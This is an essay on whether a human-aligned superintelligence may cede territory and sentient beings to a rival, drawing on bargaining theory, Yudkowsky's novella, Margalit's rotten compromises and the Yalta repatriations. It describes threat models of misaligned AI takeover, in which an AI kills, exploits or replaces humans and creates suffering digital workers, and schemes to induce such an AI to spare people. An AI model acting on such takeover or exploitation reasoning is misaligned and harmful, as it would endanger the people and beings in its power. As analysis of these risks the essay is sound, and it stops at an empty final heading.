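# Protecting Sentient Beings in Territory Ceded to a Rival Superintelligence

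## What would it mean to cede sentient beings to a rival superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the writing on the subject imagines a single such system, which either serves human values or does not. In a less familiar case, one superintelligence serves human values but cannot overrule a rival with conflicting goals without unacceptable losses. The two might avoid a war by dividing the world between them, or the part of the universe that either could reach. Some region would then belong to the rival, and humans, animals or conscious software might live there, either at the time of the division or later.

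A settlement is an agreement with a rival superintelligence that ends or avoids conflict, and ceded territory is any region the agreement leaves under the rival's control. The region may be physical, such as a planet, or computational, such as a share of the processing power in a data centre. Sentient beings are those that can have experiences that feel good or bad to them. To cede them is to agree to leave them where the rival decides what happens to them. The ethics of compromise, the law of humanitarian intervention and the history of treaties all bear on whether anyone may agree to that, although most people who shaped those fields did not have AI in mind.

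### Why divide territory instead of fighting?

Developers could create a rival by accident. In reinforcement learning, a central method for training AI, they reward a system for results that stand in for what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Researchers call the difficulty of giving AI the intended goals the alignment problem, and they call a system with other goals misaligned. Whether a superintelligence would be misaligned is uncertain. Some writers expect it to arrive at the values humans would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Philosophers dispute that intelligence leads to moral insight, and a system that recognised the right values might still not act on them.

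Ceding sentient beings also requires two powerful systems, neither far enough ahead to dictate to the other. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive by the end of the decade, gives one American company a dominant lead over its domestic competitors. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) changes that assumption so that two American competitors trail the leader by only a month. A gap that small makes it easier to imagine several powerful AIs with different goals.

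Two systems that can each hurt the other have a reason to bargain that owes nothing to goodwill, because war destroys things both want. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to humans and AI, and the same tools fit two AIs. They require no view about an AI's inner life, only that it behaves as though it had preferences. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Failure need not mean war; it could mean a standoff. The mathematician John Nash's solution selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. A later version weights the gains by bargaining power, so that the parties maximise

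(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−α)

where u is what each party gets from the agreement, d is its disagreement point, and α, between 0 and 1, is the first party's share of the bargaining power.

Suppose the two sides contest 100 star systems and value each system equally. A war would leave the side that serves human values with 40, the rival with 20, and the other 40 in ruins. If they avoid war and have equal bargaining power, they split the 40 systems that would have been ruined evenly, for a final division of 60 to 40. If the first side has three times the rival's bargaining power, it takes 30 of those 40, and the division is 70 to 30. Either way, both sides do better than by fighting.

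The formula has no term for the inhabitants of the systems that go to the rival. They have no disagreement point, and their welfare affects the result only if one of the two parties cares about it. The side that serves human values does care, so it should count suffering in ceded territory as a loss to itself when it bargains, though its bargaining power limits how much it can protect the inhabitants.

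*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that negotiation relies on a balance of power, which is a weak point in hopes for a deal between humans and AI. A predator that hunts its prey to extinction will starve, but an invasive species may face no such restraint. The paper argues that AI systems are more like the invasive species, because developers design them to do what humans do. Two superintelligences of similar strength would be closer to a balance than humanity alone would be with a superintelligence. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues more hopefully that an AI's conduct depends on its incentives, so even a misaligned, acquisitive system stronger than humans may find it better to pay for goods than to steal them. But the paper also notes that the two sides are in a condition of statelessness if no third party can enforce their agreements.

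Instead of dividing territory, rival superintelligences could avoid a war by jointly creating a successor, as an American and a Chinese AI do in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027 Response* doubts that they would, because a model's values are bound up with its entire architecture and extracting them might take too long. It suggests that the two might prefer to fight, or to agree on a "probabilistic elimination contract", which it likens to Russian roulette. Dividing territory looks easier than creating a joint successor in one respect, since neither side has to decipher or adopt the other's values, but it leaves everyone on the rival's side of the border governed by the rival's values.

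### Who would be living there?

Humans and animals already in the territory are the easiest to picture. Negotiators could ask the humans what they want, and could move them before the handover if there were somewhere to put them. They could not ask the animals, and moving all the fish in an ocean would be much harder than moving the people in a city.

The ceded territory may also contain digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may be sentient, such as AI systems or simulated people. A digital mind can be sent as data, so evacuating it might need little more than a communications link and spare hardware at the destination. This also makes an evacuation hard to complete, because any copy left behind may be another being that can suffer.

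The rival may also create sentient beings after the agreement takes effect. Unlike the number of existing inhabitants, which is fixed at signing even if nobody knows it, the number created later depends on how much matter and energy the rival controls, for how long, and what it wants. It might have no use for minds that feel and create none. But a rival that started with a million digital minds and doubled their number every year would be running about a trillion after twenty years, more than a hundred times the present human population. A territory of many star systems could presumably hold far more. At the upper end, these later beings would outnumber everyone else in the territory many times over.

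Beings who do not exist yet are also the hardest to help. The parties cannot evacuate them or hold a referendum among them. They cannot even list them in an annex to the treaty, since which beings come to exist depends partly on what the treaty allows. Evacuating every existing being could therefore leave most of the potential harm untouched. To protect beings the rival has yet to create, the parties need to agree in advance on a general rule about what it may make and do.

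### Handing over, declining to rescue, supplying the means

The simplest way to cede sentient beings to a rival is to hand over a world they already inhabit. The side that serves human values controls that world but agrees to a border that places it in the rival's territory, and the rival rules the inhabitants from then on. If the rival treats them badly, they are worse off because their former protector agreed to the border.

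Declining to rescue is different because the rival already holds the beings, perhaps in a data centre it seized early in the conflict, and the other side only promises not to come for them. Their treatment does not change when the agreement is signed, but they lose the chance that somebody would have intervened. The better that chance was, the more they lose, from very little if nobody could have freed them to perhaps everything if a rescue was feasible but would have required sacrifices.

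A settlement can also give the rival the means to create beings that suffer. The rival receives empty star systems, energy, or chips, and uses them this way years later. A grant of empty territory could do more damage than the handover of a populated planet if the rival goes on to fill it. How much of that damage is due to the settlement depends on what the rival would have had without one. In the example above, war would have left it with 20 systems and the even bargain gives it 40, so the settlement makes possible any minds it creates in the extra 20. Those minds have to be weighed against whoever lives in the 40 systems that the war would have ruined, and everyone else it would have killed.

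### A worked case: "Three Worlds Collide"

*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a novella by a well-known writer on AI risk, works through a similar dilemma. According to its introduction, the story illustrates points about metaethics (the study of what moral claims are) and rational conduct. It is set in a future where AI never worked and humans travel between stars through wormholes. The rival powers are aliens, and there are no superintelligences.

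In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship investigating an exploded star meets a ship of crystalline creatures, whom the humans come to call Babyeaters. The creatures send over an enormous archive, and the humans learn from it that a parent may spawn a hundred children and that the adults eat all but about one. The practice began when the creatures' ancestors could not feed all their young. Technology later let them prevent the surplus births, but by then their morality had formed around the practice, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children."

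In Yudkowsky's novella, the Babyeaters eat children who are already sentient. The children have full-sized brains, they talk, and they protest and scream as the adults swallow them. The narrator remarks that "preteens" would have been a better translation than "babies". The ship's engineer later works out that a swallowed child's brain resists digestion for about a month, probably in great pain. One online abstract says the Babyeaters consume infants before they reach sentience, but it seems to confuse the practice with a reform that another species proposes later.

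The crew disagree about what to do. One officer wants to destroy the alien ship, raise an army and rescue the children. Another protests that humans cannot impose their own standards, and is told that the children do not share the Babyeaters' standards either, since they run from their parents. Akon, the leader, refuses to fire on a ship that has not fired first. He sees a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. The crew also do not know what to do with rescued children who grow up wanting to eat their own. The ship's expert on aliens believes that altering their genes so that they bore only one child would make them loathe themselves. The crew reject extermination, permanent imprisonment and leaving things alone, and have no other option.

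By one officer's count, the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children each year as there are adults. If the adult population held steady, over the next ten years they would kill a hundred children for every living adult, and nearly all of those children would not yet have been conceived at the time of the argument.

A third ship then arrives, from a species far more advanced than the other two. The Super Happy People have abolished their own suffering and find human suffering unbearable, much as the humans find the eating of children unbearable. They propose to combine the values of all three species, with compensation for every change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became sentient, and would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. Humans would give up the same three things, bear extra infants and eat most of them before they became sentient.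 The Super Happy People would also start eating infants before sentience, and would learn to want more complex pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour.

The package is odd, but unlike any of the crew's own plans, it would end the children's suffering by altering the practice while leaving the Babyeaters alive and their ritual more or less intact. The Super Happy People clearly set the terms. Akon concedes that they have offered humanity more than the humans meant to offer the Babyeaters, and thinks they would have proposed the same deal from a weaker position. But the Babyeaters refuse it, and the Super Happy People destroy their ship and leave to impose the change by force.

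The humans have one other option, which is to destroy the star where the ships met. Their engineer has discovered that an ordinary starship drive can make a star explode, which cuts the wormholes attached to it. This would put humanity out of reach, but it would also cut the Super Happy People off from the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying indefinitely. It would be a pure case of declining to rescue, so Akon rejects it and accepts the offer.

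Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending" the bargain goes ahead. A quarter of the ship's crew and an unknown share of Earth's people kill themselves first, many parents killing their children too, and Akon boards a Super Happy ship to undergo the change. In the "True Ending" the officer responsible for the crew's sanity drugs Akon because Akon would keep his word. The ship returns to the human colony of Huygens, gives less than four hours' warning and blows up its star. Fifteen billion people die and the rest of humanity is permanently cut off from the aliens, but the Super Happy People can still reach the Babyeater children.

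One outcome is a merger of values and the other is a broken promise followed by separation, so neither is an agreed division of territory. The plot also removes difficulties that a real settlement would face. *Babyeater's Dilemma*, an online discussion of the story's logic, assumes that each species knows the others' values and knows that the others know its own. In the story, the Babyeaters hand over their archive unasked and the Super Happy People do not lie, so nobody has to wonder whether the children are conscious or whether the reform took place. All three species feel empathy and have a sense of fairness, but a superintelligence might have neither. The difference in strength matters even more. The Super Happy People could impose their reform on a species that refused it, but a superintelligence that cannot overrule its rival would have to offer something the rival wants in exchange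 for the same reform.

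## What might a rival do to the beings it controls?

Writers on AI risk disagree about how a superintelligence that lacks the empathy of Yudkowsky's aliens would treat the beings in its power. Most imagine a misaligned AI that has taken over the whole world. A rival that has agreed to a border has a neighbour of similar strength, which changes some of their conclusions.

### Death as a side effect, or survival on very little

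Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them all. It could use the energy in the biosphere. Even if it left the biosphere alone, it would probably harvest the sun, and the Earth would freeze. People left alive might also build another superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once people had cars. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around.

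A commenter replying beneath the essay agrees that billions might die but disputes the reasoning. The commenter guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes they hardly care about. So even a faint preference for keeping humans alive could be enough to save them. Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, and suggests that training on human writing might leave AIs with about as much concern for humans as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let the octopuses die out if saving them took very few resources.

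Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all living people die in expectation, and the chance of extinction is about 25%. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them well below a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. But the survivors might live in shelters on a planet whose oceans have boiled away. Even a billionth would matter to a rival that always wanted more, since *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about 4 billion galaxies within reach, and a billionth of those is four galaxies.

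Competition between AIs increases these dangers. An AI that has the universe to itself loses almost nothing by waiting a month, but it could lose a great deal if a competitor uses that month to claim territory. Soares's critic thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A settlement that fixed each side's share would remove much of that danger if both sides expected the border to hold. If either expected another war, the race would continue inside the border, and the inhabitants would be obstacles to it.

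### Would decision theory make a rival generous?

Some people hope that a rival that did not care about humans would still spare them for strategic reasons, because some recent versions of decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) recommend cooperating with another agent when its conduct depends on one's own. Soares has argued elsewhere that this would not help humans, because an AI that follows such a theory cooperates only if it ends up with more of what it wants. Suppose humans release an AI in return for its promise to leave them part of the universe. If they cannot understand its mind well enough to tell whether the promise is sincere, they would have released it either way, so it gains nothing by keeping its word.

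Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replies that someone else could reward the AI for sparing people. A civilisation that succeeded at alignment could simulate societies on the verge of building superintelligence, realistically enough to fool a young AI. If an AI took over a simulated Earth and spared its people, the civilisation would give it ten real planets, provided it did not torture sentient beings there. A young AI that took over the actual Earth could not rule out being in one of these simulations. Suppose it valued all planets equally and put the probability of being in a simulation at p. By sparing the Earth, it would gain 10p planets on average and lose 1 − p, so it should spare the Earth if p is greater than one in eleven.

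Soares objects that humanity's chance of success may be too small to provide the resources this would take. If survival required 75 independent events to go well, each with even odds, the chance would be about 1 in 40 billion trillion, and the survivors could barely spare one star for everyone else. Some commenters doubt that people today can commit their descendants to giving up resources. Others point out that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self. Matolcsi answers that a few willing donors would be enough.

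The scheme would do little for people in ceded territory, because it works only on an AI too early in its development to recognize a simulation. Soares's argument shows that a rival has no reason to be generous without getting something in return. This does not count against a settlement, because the side that serves human values can offer something in exchange. That side may also be much better than humans at judging whether the rival will keep its promises.

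### Why a selfish ruler might take less than everything

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks how far self-interest alone would restrain a powerful AI. The AI in Thompson's model places no value on human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own and produce. It trades for the zinc if humans can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish and that nobody can leave.

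In each period the AI can seize all the zinc or take a moderate tax. Seizing everything brings it S at first. People then see little point in producing zinc, so it gets only s in every later period. Taxing brings it T every time, where S is greater than T and T is greater than s. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Taxing is at least as good as plunder if

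T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose plunder yields 100 now (S) and 10 in each later period (s), while taxation yields 40 every period (T). Plunder then brings in an extra 60 now and loses 30 in every later period. The AI taxes as long as δ, the weight it gives the next period relative to the present one, is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might also commit to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, so that people felt safe enough to produce more.

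The same inequality applies if people can flee to a competing AI, except that output now falls because people who leave take their production with them. Thompson assumes that people lose more by fleeing than a moderate ruler would take from them, but less than they would lose to repeated plunder, so they leave only if their ruler plunders. In a settlement, the competitor would be the side that serves human values, which might take nothing. People might then leave even a moderate ruler, so to keep them the rival would have to treat them about as well as its neighbour would, or close the border. Closing it would put them in the position of Thompson's trapped population, so a guaranteed right to leave is valuable even to people who stay.

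In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has one chance to take zinc and no stake in the future. People can respond by producing only what they need, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI then either ignores them or pays them in advance to produce more. If ignoring them is worth 8 to the AI and a completed trade is worth 10, the AI will pay in advance as long as it discounts the later delivery by no more than a fifth.

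Thompson also applies the argument to slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide healthcare and education if they raised output, and would avoid torture to the extent that it lowered output. This gives slaves some protection from pointless cruelty, but none from cruelty that raises output. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds might turn out to be the most productive. A ruler with a long-term stake in their output would then have a lasting reason to keep them anxious or unhappy.

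### Subjects with nothing to sell

The model assumes that people produce something the ruler wants and cannot get with fewer resources another way. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence were better than humans at producing zinc, its processing power might be worth more on other problems, so it would leave the zinc to them. Comparative advantage explains why two parties can gain from trade if both will exist anyway, but it does not show that the stronger would keep the weaker alive, since people use land and energy that the ruler could use for something else. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can make a better trading partner out of their atoms.

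Suppose the ruler can pay a one-off cost K to replace its subjects with machines that bring in R each period, slightly more than T. Replacement pays if

(R − T) / (1 − δ) > K

If the subjects bring in 40 each period and machines would bring in 41 but cost 50 to install, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps its subjects, while a more patient ruler with a discount factor of 0.99 replaces them. Patience protects people from plunder in Thompson's model, but here it makes replacing them more attractive.

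Thompson briefly considers an AI that wants nothing humans have and harms them only as a side effect, for instance through pollution. Humans could bribe it to stop, and would have more reason to find the money as the harm grew. But those in ceded territory would probably have nothing to offer, so the payment would have to come from outside it.

The model does not cover animals or digital minds, which would have even less protection under it. A hen, for example, cannot bargain by threatening to lay fewer eggs or move to a kinder farm. Farmers have a lasting stake in what their animals produce, and they do maintain their herds and flocks, but they keep many animals in conditions that maximise production at the expense of welfare. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

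A digital worker might be even worse off. If the ruler can reset it after each task, or copy one that works equally hard no matter how badly the ruler treats it, plunder no longer reduces later output. Then s equals S and the left side of Thompson's inequality is zero, so restraint isn't worthwhile for the ruler, however patient it is.

### Suffering as a by-product

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Even if only a tiny fraction of those minds suffered, the total suffering could be far greater than any in history.

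An AI could cause suffering on this scale without wanting anyone to suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be a simple way to do so. A superintelligence that needed huge numbers of robots or software agents might build them to feel something like pain if that made them work better. Sotala and Gloor call these suffering subroutines. Humans evolved empathy towards each other for reasons that might not apply to such an AI, so it might not see the pain as a reason to avoid building them this way.

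The workers might not feel pleasure to make up for their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A ruler that wanted tight control might therefore find fear useful but have little reason to let its workers feel joy.

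A superintelligence could also harm sentient beings by simulating them. It might run detailed simulations of people to study their psychology, then delete them. A rival whose neighbour served human values would have an obvious reason to study how humans think. It might also rerun the evolution of life to estimate how common other civilisations are, repeating the suffering of wild animals in the process. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

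Nobody knows how much of this would involve suffering. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as one theory holds, most of an AI's subroutines may not suffer. Others have proposed minds that respond to different degrees of pleasure without needing pain. An indifferent rival might switch to such minds if they worked as well, or if somebody compensated it for any loss in performance.

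Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, suggests that a rival with modest goals could cause more suffering than an insatiable one. An AI maximizing the number of paperclips has a reason not to waste resources on simulations, while an AI protecting a single paperclip needs few resources for that goal and has nearly all of them left for simulations, research and defence. But Gloor notes that the protector may be easier to compromise with. In a settlement, it could give up a great deal of territory with little effect on its goal.

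### Would a weaker rival be worse?

*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (2026), an online essay about artificial superintelligences (ASIs), argues that among AIs that defeat humanity, those that are less capable when they turn on it are likely to cause more suffering. A weaker AI has to fight a longer and cruder war. It also relies on humans for things it cannot yet make, much as humans rely on farm animals because they cannot yet produce meat cheaply without them. A stronger AI could win within days and build whatever it needed from scratch. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also says that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no practical use for humans and therefore no motive to exploit them.

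This is plausible for humans and animals who already exist. A settlement might well leave a rival in the dangerous middle range, where it can rule people but still needs them, and its treatment of them would matter most in the early years. The claim about total suffering is much weaker, because a more capable rival could create far more digital minds. The essay concedes that engineered substitutes might suffer if they were sentient. Replacing a billion human workers with a trillion sentient programs would end the exploitation of humans but could greatly increase total suffering.

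A rival would not necessarily give up sentient workers as its abilities grew. The essay's comparison with farming supports this caution, since people developed factory farming as they became much more capable over the last few centuries. Cultured meat may eventually end factory farming, but a rival would give up sentient workers only if workers that cannot suffer used fewer resources or did better work.

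### Near misses and deliberate cruelty

Failures of alignment could differ greatly in how much suffering they cause, so Gloor argues for "fail-safe" measures that make the worst outcomes less likely even if AI escapes control. Avoiding the worst outcomes may require much less than getting everything right, which takes the right developers, the right values and a working method of instilling them. One proposal is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the AI fails certain safety tests.

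A rival with almost human values could be a worse ruler than one that cared only about paperclips. An AI that cared nothing for sentient beings might create some as tools, but one with a slightly wrong idea of a good life might fill its territory with miserable people because it mistook their condition for happiness. Sotala and Gloor also describe Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that contains a complete description of human values. A small error could reverse the sign of its goal and make it maximise whatever humans most want to avoid, so Yudkowsky proposes never giving an AI such a description.

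Deliberate cruelty could also come from the people who build an AI. They might want to punish members of a group they hate, or give every living person, including sadists, a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. Redwood Research thinks a misaligned AI is unlikely to actively want to kill or drastically alter humans, but does not rule it out, because training makes humans so salient to these systems. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* lists near misses and misuse among the ways people alive today could end up suffering, though it describes extinction as the more likely result of misalignment.

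The case for ceding anyone to an indifferent rival depends on terms that cover every way it could harm them. It might kill the existing inhabitants as a side effect or exploit them until it could replace them, and it might later create workers and simulations that suffer. It would do these things because they were convenient, so it should accept a ban if the other side offers it something it values more than that convenience.

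That bargain does not work with a rival that values suffering for its own sake. Such a rival might agree to cause less suffering in exchange for something else, but it would demand more in return and have a lasting motive to cheat. The terms would need to limit its power to hurt anyone, by moving the inhabitants out and leaving it as little territory and computing power as possible. Extortion is a separate danger, since even a rival indifferent to suffering could threaten to create it once it learned that its neighbour would make concessions to prevent it.

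## May a settlement ever leave people under a cruel ruler?

Even the best terms a rival would accept might leave some people at serious risk of cruelty. On one view, nobody may sign such an agreement, however bad the alternative. The philosopher Avishai Margalit developed this view in two lectures, *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2005). In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), a talk presenting his book of the same name, he says people must avoid "rotten" compromises "come what may".

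Margalit otherwise strongly defends compromise, even with people who have behaved unjustly. The ban covers only a tiny share of political agreements, and its force depends on exactly which ones Margalit includes.

### What makes a compromise rotten

Margalit distinguishes two senses of "compromise". In the thin sense, a compromise is any deal that leaves both sides better off than no deal. In Genesis, for example, Abraham buys a burial place from Ephron for 400 silver shekels. If the site was worth 450 to Abraham and 200 to Ephron, any price in between would have been a thin compromise. In the fuller sense, both sides also give something up to break a deadlock, neither coerces the other, and each shows some recognition that the other has a legitimate point of view.

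A settlement with a rival superintelligence might be a compromise only in the thin sense, because each side would be threatening the other with war, and the side that serves human values might not see the rival's goal of turning planets into paperclips as legitimate. Margalit accepts, however, that coercion comes in degrees and that some deals made under pressure are still compromises.

Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a regime of systematic cruelty and humiliation. Cruelty here means wilfully causing pain and distress, and humiliation means treating humans as nonhumans. He calls a regime that combines the two inhuman. On his account, morality concerns how people should treat one another simply because they are all human. A regime that denies the humanity of some of its subjects therefore attacks the basis of morality as well as breaking its rules.

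Short of that limit, Margalit would give up a good deal of justice for a lasting peace. In his thought experiment, a state called Over-Dog has seized two provinces, Bread and Butter, from its neighbour Under-Dog. Bread is full of people, whom the occupiers treat brutally. Butter is almost empty, but it has natural gas and a cemetery that Under-Dog's people revere. Over-Dog offers to return one province if Under-Dog renounces the other for good. Margalit thinks that Under-Dog may take Bread, but that taking Butter and abandoning the people of Bread would be rotten. He also thinks that if Under-Dog takes Bread, it must keep its promise about Butter, because peace treaties are worth little if people treat them as ceasefires.

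In another version, Over-Dog offers only Butter and wants Under-Dog to promise never to try to regain Bread. Margalit would refuse unless the agreement also ended the cruelty in Bread. A rival superintelligence could similarly offer empty star systems in return for a promise never to try to regain territory where it holds a population captive.

### Munich and Yalta

At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia where most people were ethnic Germans. Hitler promised to make no more territorial demands in Europe, but six months later his army seized the rest of the country.

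Margalit thinks the agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of its terms. Hitler rejected the very idea of a shared humanity, and Margalit calls this radical evil. If Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of Germany's democratic Weimar Republic, had asked for the same territory in the name of the Sudeten Germans' right to self-determination, he would have been making a moral argument, even if a flawed one. In Margalit's view, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, sincerely wanted peace, and trusting a serial betrayer was a blunder rather than a sin.

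The agreement that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached at Yalta in February 1945 was rotten because of what the Western Allies accepted. John Gray, reviewing Margalit's book for The New York Review of Books, reports the charges that it legitimated Stalin's rule over Eastern Europe and made possible the forced return of Soviet citizens who had ended up in the West during the war.

According to *Forgotten Yalta* (2021), from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, the Americans and British wanted their own people back quickly, while Moscow wanted every Soviet citizen back, willing or not. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Reciprocal Agreement on Prisoners of War* (1945), dated three days before the signing, requires each side to hold the other's liberated citizens in separate camps until it hands them over. The draft covers food, clothing, transport and cash advances, but has no clause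 about people who did not want to go.

The Institute of National Remembrance estimates that more than 2 million Soviet citizens came under Soviet control in Germany and Austria between May and September 1945. *Ambiguous Homecoming* (Bernstein, 2019) puts the number who returned from all parts of Europe in 1944–46 at five million. Soviet officials counted another 450,000 who refused to return, but EuropeNow's review of Bernstein's later book, *Return to the Motherland*, says this figure may be too low.

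Most of the people the Allies returned to the Soviet Union went home, back into the army or into labour battalions, according to archives opened in the 1990s. Some early Western accounts had held that the Soviet authorities executed most of them or sent them to the Gulag, the system of forced-labour camps. Of about 1.5 million returning prisoners of war, roughly 43% went back into the army, 22% went into labour battalions, 20% went home and 15% were handed to the secret police. Among civilians, 80% went home and about 2% were handed to the secret police.

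Historians still differ over how to describe what happened to most returnees. Bernstein's article describes an overstretched state that could hardly keep track of them, and says their worst troubles often came from soldiers, local bosses and neighbours. EuropeNow's account of the later book emphasises persecution more, including hard labour and years of police suspicion. People who had fought for Germany could expect worse. A University of Nottingham briefing paper says the Allies sent many such men to captivity, forced labour and death, sometimes with their wives and children.

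A 15% chance of arrest is much better than near-certain death, so the evidence from the archives matters a great deal to anyone comparing amounts of harm. It matters less to Margalit, who regards the forced return of prisoners to Stalin's Russia as a crime against humanity.

### Would an indifferent superintelligence count as inhuman?

Margalit's examples are all human rulers, most of whom despised their victims. An indifferent rival would not despise anyone, but it could still run an inhuman regime. When an audience member asked in 2009 how people become evil, Margalit replied that "evil" described behaviour, not character. Margalit treats slavery as a clear case of cruelty and humiliation, even though owners often kept slaves for profit. A rival that worked people to exhaustion to raise output would be doing much the same. It would also be treating humans quite literally as nonhumans, as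 equipment or obstacles.

It is less clear whether the definition covers a rival that would kill everyone painlessly in an afternoon, because there would be no regime afterwards. But Margalit also counts treaties based on genocide as rotten, so knowingly handing people to such a rival would presumably qualify. At the other extreme, a rival might fence off a poor but peaceful reserve and ignore it. Leaving people there might be what Margalit calls a shabby compromise, which is unjust but may be acceptable for the sake of peace.

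It is harder to say whether a rival could make an agreement rotten just by signing it, as Hitler did at Munich. Unlike Hitler, an AI that wants paperclips is not trying to abolish morality. But Margalit defends Churchill's wartime alliance with Stalin partly by arguing that Stalinism kept a perverse version of the idea of shared humanity, and an indifferent AI might have no such idea. Such an AI is not much like either Hitler or Stalin, so it seems better to judge the settlement by its terms.

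The definition does not cover animals, because they cannot be humiliated if humiliation means treating humans as nonhumans. A simulated person is a borderline case, with a human psychology but no membership of the species. The definition could be broadened by dropping humiliation and counting any system of severe cruelty to sentient beings as inhuman. But many governments permit factory farming, and an absolute ban on agreements that help to maintain such a system could rule out much of ordinary diplomacy and trade, so a rule that protected every sentient being would probably need exceptions.

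### How absolute is the ban?

Margalit's position has exceptions. In the 2005 lectures, Margalit concedes that "come what may" is an overstatement, and that people should accept a rotten compromise if it is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. In the 2009 talk, Margalit uses the absolute wording again. But when someone asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, Margalit said it might be right to deal with them if the weapons amounted to coercion, and admitted having no general answer. A rival superintelligence too strong to defeat could fall under either exception.

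An unnamed reviewer in Commonweal finds the rule ambiguous. Margalit says that signing an agreement with a regime can give it legitimacy. If legitimacy helps keep a regime in power, any agreement with an inhuman regime maintains it, so the rule forbids even the alliance with Stalin. The reviewer suggests that Margalit must mean that people should not make agreements with inhuman regimes unless doing so helps combat even worse ones.

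Gray accepts Margalit's verdicts on Munich, Yalta and the wartime alliance, but thinks Soviet communism, like Nazism, was radically evil, because Lenin had already placed whole classes of people outside morality. On this view, Churchill was right to ally with one radical evil against another. If so, the character of the other party cannot by itself determine whether an agreement is permissible.

The theologian Nigel Biggar, in *Compromise*, goes further and doubts that Yalta was rotten. The Red Army already held much of Eastern Europe, and Biggar argues that it is not wrong to acquiesce in cruelty one is powerless to stop. He also argues that the Western Allies had only a secondary responsibility for the Soviet citizens they returned, could not know what Stalin would do to them, and needed the alliance against Germany. Biggar adds that the returnees had fought for the Nazis and so arguably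 deserved some punishment. Some had fought for the Nazis, but Bernstein describes a population of forced labourers, refugees and prisoners of war.

Biggar is persuasive about Eastern Europe, where refusing to sign would not have made any Soviet troops leave. His argument is much weaker for the people held in the Allies' own camps. Margalit found no evidence that insisting on voluntary return would have broken the alliance or delayed the release of British and American prisoners. Gray puts the number of those prisoners at about 25,000. Uncertainty about what Stalin would do reduced the expected harm, but the returnees bore the risk.

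Refusing to sign can also leave the victims worse off, as James Madison argued about the United States Constitution. The Constitution tolerated slavery and allowed the import of slaves until 1808. Madison disliked the delay, but pointed out that the imports could have continued forever under the previous arrangement. Margalit replies that nobody may sacrifice one generation for the next, although people may choose hardship for their own children's sake. A compromise that tolerates cruelty must therefore offer a realistic prospect of ending it within a generation, unless the compromise is the only way to prevent something much worse.

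Biggar is willing to wait longer than Margalit. In 1902, at the end of the Second Boer War, Britain left the question of black Africans' rights to the defeated Boer republics. Biggar defends this as a tactical delay, because pressing the matter might have restarted the war and the British hoped to settle it later by political means. Black South Africans first voted in a national election on equal terms with whites 92 years later, in 1994, which is a strong argument for Margalit's deadline.

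The deadline would have to be much shorter for some digital minds. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through thirty subjective years in eleven days. If a settlement gave the rival twenty years to phase out a cruel practice, such a mind could endure it for 20,000 subjective years.

Margalit's other reason for refusing to sign is that signing legitimates a cruel regime, even when it changes nothing in practice. With only two powers and no others to influence, legitimacy might add little to the rival's strength. The more tangible loss is the signatory's claim to intervene later. It could keep that claim by agreeing to a truce without recognising the rival's rule, but a truce would leave the inhabitants under a ruler preparing for another war.

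### Comparing the harm

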